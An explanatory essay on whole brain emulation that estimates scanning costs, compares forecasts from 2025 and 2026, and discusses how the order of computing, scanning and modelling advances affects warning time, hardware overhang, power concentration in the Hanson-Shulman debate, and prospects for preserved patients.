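The essay estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. Their components would cost $1–2 billion with mass production, compared with $4 billion at current research prices. Technicians would divide the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and handling the tissue would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers, or robots to replace them.

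Doing it in three months would take four times as many microscopes, about 64,000. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so someone would have to build more factories first. AI could help design and run them, but money and physical supplies would still limit how fast production grew.

The estimate is rough. The author says that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices, and the one on scanning contains mistakes. A one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold would be 16 millimetres wide, not 16 centimetres as the appendix has it. The appendix also gives 6.5 hours as the time to image a block, although 16,000 microscopes working for a year would spend nearly five days on each. These mistakes don't affect the number of microscopes, which is based on the imaging speed. The greater doubt is still whether the fast optics can work at the resolution an emulation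 needs.

More microscopes can't remove every delay. The chemical preparation takes several weeks no matter how many blocks the laboratory processes at once. If the scan misses an important protein, nobody can go back and look for it. And researchers have to keep some real mice for a year to check whether an emulated mouse remembers something a year later as real mice do.

Schons, who is more sceptical that AI will transform the timetable, adds that much of the skill comes from years of practice in laboratories. A simple formula shows how much depends on the share of the work that AI can do. If a project has T years left, a share a of that time is work AI can do, and AI does it s times faster, the new time is

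T × (1 − a + a / s)

Suppose modelling would take another 30 years without AI, and AI does its share of the work 100 times faster. Modelling would then take about nine years if AI can do 70 per cent of the work, and about 21 years if it can do only 30 per cent. Making the AI even faster would barely shorten either time.

The essay and Schons also differ on how often researchers will have to start again. The essay allows for a few batches of neurons and one or two attempts with a mouse. If each round of growing neurons and testing a model takes three to seven months, twenty rounds would take five to twelve years. A few rounds seem optimistic given the long history of incomplete models of the worm, although researchers have never had cheap expert labour to try again immediately.

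AI would probably shorten modelling more than scanning, since a larger share of modelling is analysis. For an emulation at level 4 or a simple version of level 5, the last requirement met could then be the supply of microscopes or the experiments on living cells. The essay doesn't predict which. At level 6 and above, computing could still be last.

None of this will happen quickly unless someone is willing to pay for it. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, far more than hiring a person to do the same work or, according to the essay's forecast, using AI.

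### Dates from 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of a human emulation range from the 2040s to well into the next century.

| Forecast | Small animals | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or young fish in 3–8 years | 2030s, for about $1 billion | Late 2040s, for tens of billions |
| Survey of neuroscientists, 2024 | Worm in 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |

Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the later ones depend on success with a small animal. A mouse emulation could take ten more years and a human one another 20 to 50, which would put the human date as late as about the end of the century. The Allen Institute published similar expectations in May 2026, describing human emulation as "a few decades away". Its researcher Anton Arkhipov and Schons both worked on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so these forecasts are hardly independent.

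Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075, 50 per cent by 2125 and 90 per cent by 2200. Respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the 2125 median is only approximate. Only about 7 per cent of those who received the survey replied.

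Schons and the neuroscientists were also forecasting different things. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, without any one person's memories or personality. The neuroscientists in the survey were forecasting an emulation that behaves indistinguishably from the particular brain it copies, which is much harder to achieve and closer to what people hope for from uploading.

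The survey didn't ask which requirement would be met last, but its dates suggest that respondents didn't expect it to be computing. A human brain needs about 1,000 times as much computing as a mouse brain, or ten doublings. That would take 20 to 25 years at recent rates, but the median dates for mouse and human are 60 years apart. Respondents who expected computing to determine the timing would presumably have put the dates closer together. Scanning, funding or ethics may explain the rest of the gap.

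The neuroscientists' median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that an emulation could in principle reproduce an animal's long-term memories from its preserved brain, using recordings only from other members of its species. The figure rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also made detailed recordings from that animal's own cells. This is relevant to the medicine-first view because, if the neuroscientists are right, recording from a living patient would improve the chance of preserving that person, even when the final scan is destructive. But today's implants record from far too few cells to provide that level of detail.

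Forecasts for uploading a worm vary widely with the definition of success. The page for Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, also lists related questions. Forecasters there gave a 33 per cent chance that leading computational neuroscientists would accept a worm as uploaded before 2030. The median date for a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90 per cent accuracy was 2063, but only ten people had answered that question, so it is weak evidence. Forecasters also gave a 58 per cent chance that a wiring map on the scale of an exabyte, roughly the raw data from a whole mouse brain, would be published by June 2031.

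None of these forecasts accounts for the possibility that AI takes over most scientific work first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

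If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and the forum essay is right about the physical work, a well-funded project could produce a human emulation before 2040, earlier than Schons expects and decades before the survey's central date. Without such AI, or without a sponsor willing to build tens of thousands of microscopes, the later dates are more believable.

Work on a young zebrafish will give an earlier sign of whether modelling is speeding up. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 of its neurons as it behaved, then scanned the same brain. Schons reported that they expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. Researchers could then directly test a model built from the map by checking whether it predicts recordings they had held back.

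## What each order implies for warning, speed and power

When IBM announced a simulation of a cat-sized brain in 2009, Koene welcomed it as a measure of how far computing had come. Hanson agreed that the news was important but thought it was bad. In *Bad Emulation Advance* (Hanson, 2009), he argued that it matters which requirement for brain emulation is met last, and that people should hope it is computing.

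### Hanson's three cases

If computing comes last, Hanson expects a gradual and fairly predictable change. The first emulations would be very expensive to run, and they would take over jobs slowly as steady improvements in chips lowered the cost. He also worried less about one group monopolizing the technology, because computing is a large industry with many competing producers. This competition is less reassuring now that NVIDIA makes the standard chips for AI.

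Scanning also improves fairly gradually, but the industry is small, so a single large investment could push it ahead unexpectedly. Hanson was more concerned about copying, because one finished scan can supply as many workers as there are computers to run them. He imagined billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. By the time a hundredth person was scanned, copies of the first few might hold most of the jobs. The team that made the first scan could become very powerful unless it had already agreed to share the gains with other teams.

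Hanson thought progress in modelling cells was the hardest to predict. If modelling comes last, a burst of insight could make emulation possible before anyone is prepared. The team with the insight might gain a large economic and military advantage, and displaced workers would have little time to adjust.

Research on worms and flies only partly supports this idea of sudden insight, because those models have mostly improved as researchers measured more. But steady progress in knowledge can produce a jump in usefulness. An emulation that can't form memories is of little use to an employer, but one more correction might make it a capable worker.

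Scanning could still be needed even if builders had a detailed model of the brain. A reader suggested under the post that they could skip scanning by running the model as a baby and letting it grow up. But a newborn's brain already has a great deal of wiring, so they would need either a scan of a newborn or a model of how a brain grows in the womb, which could be harder to produce than a scan.

Even a "gradual" transition could be fast. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson extrapolates from earlier changes such as the shifts to farming and industry. He suggests a transition of ten years or less, after which the economy would double roughly every month.

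### What spare computing does to the price

Suppose that in 2035 a project can buy a computer able to run one emulation for $500 million, but nobody finishes the model until 2055. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it halves eight times while the computers wait:

2^(20 ÷ 2.5) = 2⁸ = 256

The first emulation then needs about $2 million of hardware, 1/256 of the 2035 price. A project that still has $500 million can run 256 copies at the speed of a living brain, 16 copies at 16 times that speed, or one copy at 256 times that speed, which would do a year of thinking in about 34 hours. Salamon (2011) makes the same argument about AI: if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when the software is ready may be able to run it far faster than a human thinks.

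Running an emulation faster is harder than running more copies of it. A signal takes roughly a millisecond to pass from one neuron to the next, so a computer running an emulation 256 times faster than a biological brain has about four millionths of a second to deliver each signal. That is close to the limit for a large data centre's network, and an emulation running 10,000 times faster than the brain would need a much more compact machine.

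The next table shows when emulations would become cheaper than human workers. It assumes a machine lasts five years, so a $500 million machine costs $100 million a year. It excludes the cost of electricity, which would slow the fall in price.

| | Emulation arrives in 2035, computing last | Arrives in 2055, modelling last | Arrives in 2075, modelling last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of one emulation on arrival | $100 million | $390,000 | $1,500 |
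| Cheaper than a person paid $10 million a year | 2043 | On arrival | On arrival |
| Cheaper than a person paid $1 million a year | 2052 | On arrival | On arrival |
| Cheaper than a person paid $100,000 a year | 2060 | 2060 | On arrival |

A worker paid $100,000 faces cheaper competition in 2060 whether emulation arrives in 2035 or 2055, because chip prices follow the same path in both cases. People have 25 years to prepare in the first case and five in the second. A delay in modelling therefore shortens the period in which emulations exist but cost too much to replace many people, without making job losses come any sooner. If the delay lasts until 2075, an emulation costs less than almost any worker on the day it first runs.

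Some runs of Sandberg's 2014 model produced far larger overhangs than these. A small overhang may already exist. If each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, the largest AI data centre could run about 40 to 150 copies if anyone had the model and the scan.

### How much people would see coming

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that the order affects how much warning people get before emulations arrive.

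If computing is the last technology to be ready, outsiders can follow chip prices and estimate when emulation will arrive. They may also see human emulations running at a hundredth of normal speed years before anyone can afford a fast one. If scanning is last, someone has to build and house thousands of microscopes, which would be hard to hide. If modelling is last, there are fewer signs, because the decisive advance may be a set of equations on a laboratory's own computers.

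A commenter on Grace's guide gives another reason to expect a jump. Engineers usually design a technology step by step, but emulation would copy one that already exists. The commenter compares this to an advanced civilisation keeping its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People could improve their lock-picking tools for years and get none of the nanotechnology, then get all of it after one more improvement. Another reader replied that the brain is less all-or-nothing than a lock, because partial understanding can be useful and can reduce the computing an emulation needs.

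Animal emulations should provide some warning as well. A working mouse emulation would show that the modelling methods were nearly good enough for humans. If one were built today, a human emulation would still be many years away, since somebody would have to scan a far larger brain. But if a human scan and a fast enough computer already existed, the human emulation might take only as long as adapting and testing the model.

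### What this means for the two views

If the medicine-first view is right, emulation arrives gradually as long as computing is the last technology to be ready. If scanning is last, Hanson's worry about copies of a few people applies, no matter how much doctors contributed to the model.

Gradual replacement would be slower. But once no living brain tissue remains, the patient's mind runs entirely on artificial parts. If the contents of those parts can be read out, the patient can be copied as easily as a scanned brain can. So a slow medical process could still end with many copies of the first fully converted patients suddenly appearing. Regulators could require parts that prevent readout, though a patient might well want a backup.

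The hardware-first view implies an overhang of spare computing power whether scanning or modelling comes last, so many cheap copies could follow soon after the first emulation. They would come as a surprise only if modelling came last, because if scanning came last, the project to scan a human brain would be large and visible enough to give warning.

AI could change which of these happens. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion that includes Sandberg, ranks the parts of an emulation project by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing neurons in images, which has been getting faster since 2017, comes first. Modelling a nervous system from its wiring comes next. Designing microscopes is harder to automate, and manufacturing and repairing them is harder still. On this ranking, AI would make it more likely that scanning comes last, which would give people more warning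 but leave the first emulations based on very few people. But the participants also thought AI would struggle to work out what a failing model is missing, a problem that has held up research on the worm for decades.

### Hanson and Shulman on a takeover

In November 2008, Hanson debated Carl Shulman, a researcher interested in the risks of advanced AI, about whether the first team to build an emulation could take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

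Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain when an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than $1 billion, and most to fail. When one succeeded, investors would rush to fund its rivals, and he couldn't see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The first emulations might be too expensive to sell, so the leader would have to cut their cost and then win over regulators and customers, while its methods leaked out. The winners might become immensely rich, and their country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson didn't expect the winners to rule it.

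Shulman replied that the leader could keep its emulations and put them to work on making better ones. Once a copy of an engineer costs less than an engineer's salary, the team's research is limited only by its computers. He described this with a short equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years spent improving the emulations, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. As s grows, the software improves and e rises, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who improve the software further. However e depends on s, a team with 256 times as much hardware reaches any given level of efficiency in 1/256 of the time, so ten years of progress would take about two weeks.

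The equation treats all researcher-years as equal, which is its main weakness. Sandberg observed in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because some discoveries have to wait for others. Running each copy faster avoids part of this problem, since a researcher can then finish successive steps sooner. It doesn't speed up cell growth or the construction of chip factories, but the team would be improving software and could run many of its tests on computers.

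Shulman suggested several ways to get the hardware. A government could hand over much of the nation's server capacity. A private company could sell music, books and games made by fast emulations without revealing who had made them, or quietly approach a few billionaires. But he thought any government that understood the technology would take over the company. The government could then scan only loyal experts, test the copies thoroughly, and restore them from saved versions if their values drifted.

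Hanson answered that emulations aren't free to the team that owns them, because a team that uses them for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that until the leader shares its method, only the leader can turn money into research so cheaply. This seems right for as long as the method stays secret. Hanson also doubted that copies would stay united, since even twins fight. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010) that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

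The order in which the requirements are met explains much of this disagreement. Hanson allowed for first emulations that cost more than human workers, as they would if computing came last. In that case, a year's lead is worth little, because copies are too expensive to use as researchers and chip prices fall by only about a quarter in a year. Shulman's argument applies once a copy costs less than a human worker. If modelling came last and the leader could run emulated researchers 256 times faster than people, a year's lead would give each of them 256 years to think.

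In Miller's own scenario, a gradual arrival could be dangerous too. He imagined a group that spends $300 million to rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, to run one emulation at a tenth of normal speed. The emulation would be useless as a worker, but it would convince everyone that cheap ones were coming. Miller expected governments to then spend trillions of dollars on a race and take risks with safety to win it, so early warning would help only if governments used it to cooperate.

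Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about what would happen after emulations spread. Shulman pictured millions of copies of one programmer, all trained in a computer language that falls out of use. They can no longer pay for the computers they run on, so the owners plan to switch them off. Shulman argued that if the owners had enough control to make the copies accept this, someone could use the same control to rule the world. Hanson replied that many poor societies have accepted early death and vast inequality without becoming totalitarian. He suggested offering obsolete copies retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world, or training each group in several skills so that they wouldn't all become obsolete together.

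Bostrom worries more than Hanson about having many competitors. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the same reading guide, a slower transition may be easier to control but has the drawback of being more likely to leave power divided among rivals. Hanson relies on those rivals to keep the leader in check.

### Which research to speed up

Hanson wrote that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding "exactly the wrong research" by spending at least $40 million on a chip that would simulate 10 billion neurons on no more than a kilowatt of power. Better brain hardware makes it less likely that computing will come last, so he thought the agency should have been working on cell models instead.

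Shulman and Sandberg (2010) reached a similar position by a different argument. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* examines the claim, made by Moravec and others, that cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI before 2060. In Sandberg's summary of their talk, they reply that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a matching growth in machine intelligence. If software is the limit, AI will arrive late, when there is plenty of spare hardware, and its effects will be sudden. If hardware is the limit, the first AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and growth will have to wait for more machines. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to construct a consistent case for a late but smooth arrival.

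AI has since advanced quickly on much larger computers, so their evidence now looks weak for AI. It holds up better for brain models, which have grown to the size of a human brain without becoming emulations. Sandberg warned that emulation would have the same overhang if neuroscience held it back, and suggested putting more work into scanning and neuroscience to avoid this.

The most practical objection to Hanson's advice is that cancelling a special brain chip project would barely change when computers are ready, because the market for such chips is so small. NVIDIA's sales in a single quarter of 2026 were nearly 3,000 times DARPA's $40 million. Sandberg doubted that anyone would want to slow down chips in general. The other half of the advice is to finish the brain science sooner. If researchers in the example above finished the model in 2045 instead of 2055, the overhang would fall from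 256-fold to 16-fold, but only if scanning were also ready by 2045. Funders would therefore have to speed up both.

Hanson's case against brain hardware is also weaker if an emulation has to include the chemistry inside cells. Computing could then be ready decades after the other technologies, and better chips would make emulation possible sooner but still leave little spare capacity.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, agree that the order affects the risk and that earlier emulation is probably safer, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. But they tentatively add that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations could then start at once. That order is hard to reconcile with Hanson's ranking, because it puts modelling last. A stock of scans from many people would prevent the first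 few emulations from taking all the jobs, but people would have less warning and there would be more spare hardware. Which matters more depends on whether one fears a sudden change more than a world run by copies of a few people.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think computer security may matter a lot. If criminals or hostile states can easily steal processing time, whoever steals the most can run the most emulations, and publishing the methods openly could make things worse. Open research looks safer if owners can protect their computers.

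Another worry is that research on brain models will be used to build AI before anyone completes an emulation. Daniel Eth (2017) reports Bostrom's view that AI based loosely on the brain is less safe than either an emulation or AI designed from scratch. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* presents this as less of a concern, citing a discussion in which Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. A project can copy a brain's wiring without discovering how it learns, so scanning seems safer to speed up than modelling in this respect.

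Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls the balance of risks and benefits "murky", which makes it hard to say whether funders should speed up this research. The overhang argument is a reason not to slow it down, as long as chips keep improving anyway.

### Whether a patient can wait

A person dying now can benefit from emulation only if their brain can be preserved until the last requirement is met. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree in most of their published debate, but Hanson titled one of its last chapters "We Agree: Get Froze".

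There is only weak evidence that an emulation made from a preserved brain would keep the person's memories. The prize-winning preservation of a rabbit's brain shows only what technicians can do with a healthy animal in a laboratory. Nobody can yet run a proper test, which would be to teach an animal something, preserve its brain, emulate it, and see whether the emulation remembers. For now the best guide is the 2024 survey of neuroscientists, in which the median estimate of the chance of recovering an animal's memories this way was 40 per cent. The odds would probably be worse for a patient who dies in hospital hours before preservation begins.

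The brain also has to stay safe in storage. If the storage company had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a brain preserved in 2026 would have a 75 per cent chance of lasting until 2055 and a 37 per cent chance of lasting until 2125. Multiplying these by the survey's 40 per cent gives about 30 per cent for 2055 and 15 per cent for 2125, before allowing for poor preservation or a lack of money.

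The price of mapping a brain could add decades to the wait. The first map of a human brain might cost $100 billion. If the price then halved every two and a half years, as the price of computing does in the example above, it would take another fifty years to fall to $100,000. By then, copies of other people might be doing most of the paid work, so a newly emulated patient could struggle to earn a living, although an overhang would make the patient cheap to run.

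The order also affects when a patient should agree to a destructive scan. If only computing is missing, the scan data can be stored, with backups in several places, until computers are ready. If modelling is unfinished, the patient would do better to stay frozen, because nobody knows for certain which proteins the scan needs to record, and scanning destroys the only original.

The level of detail an emulation needs matters even more. If it needs only the wiring and a few properties of each cell, good preservation has a reasonable chance of keeping enough information, and computers are already fast enough or nearly so. If it needs the concentrations of chemicals that change within minutes of death, computers may well be the last thing to be ready, but a preserved brain may no longer contain that information. The patients with the best chance of being emulated would therefore probably wake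 up in a world where computers had become fast enough before the brain science was ready, and where anyone with their scan could make many copies of them cheaply.
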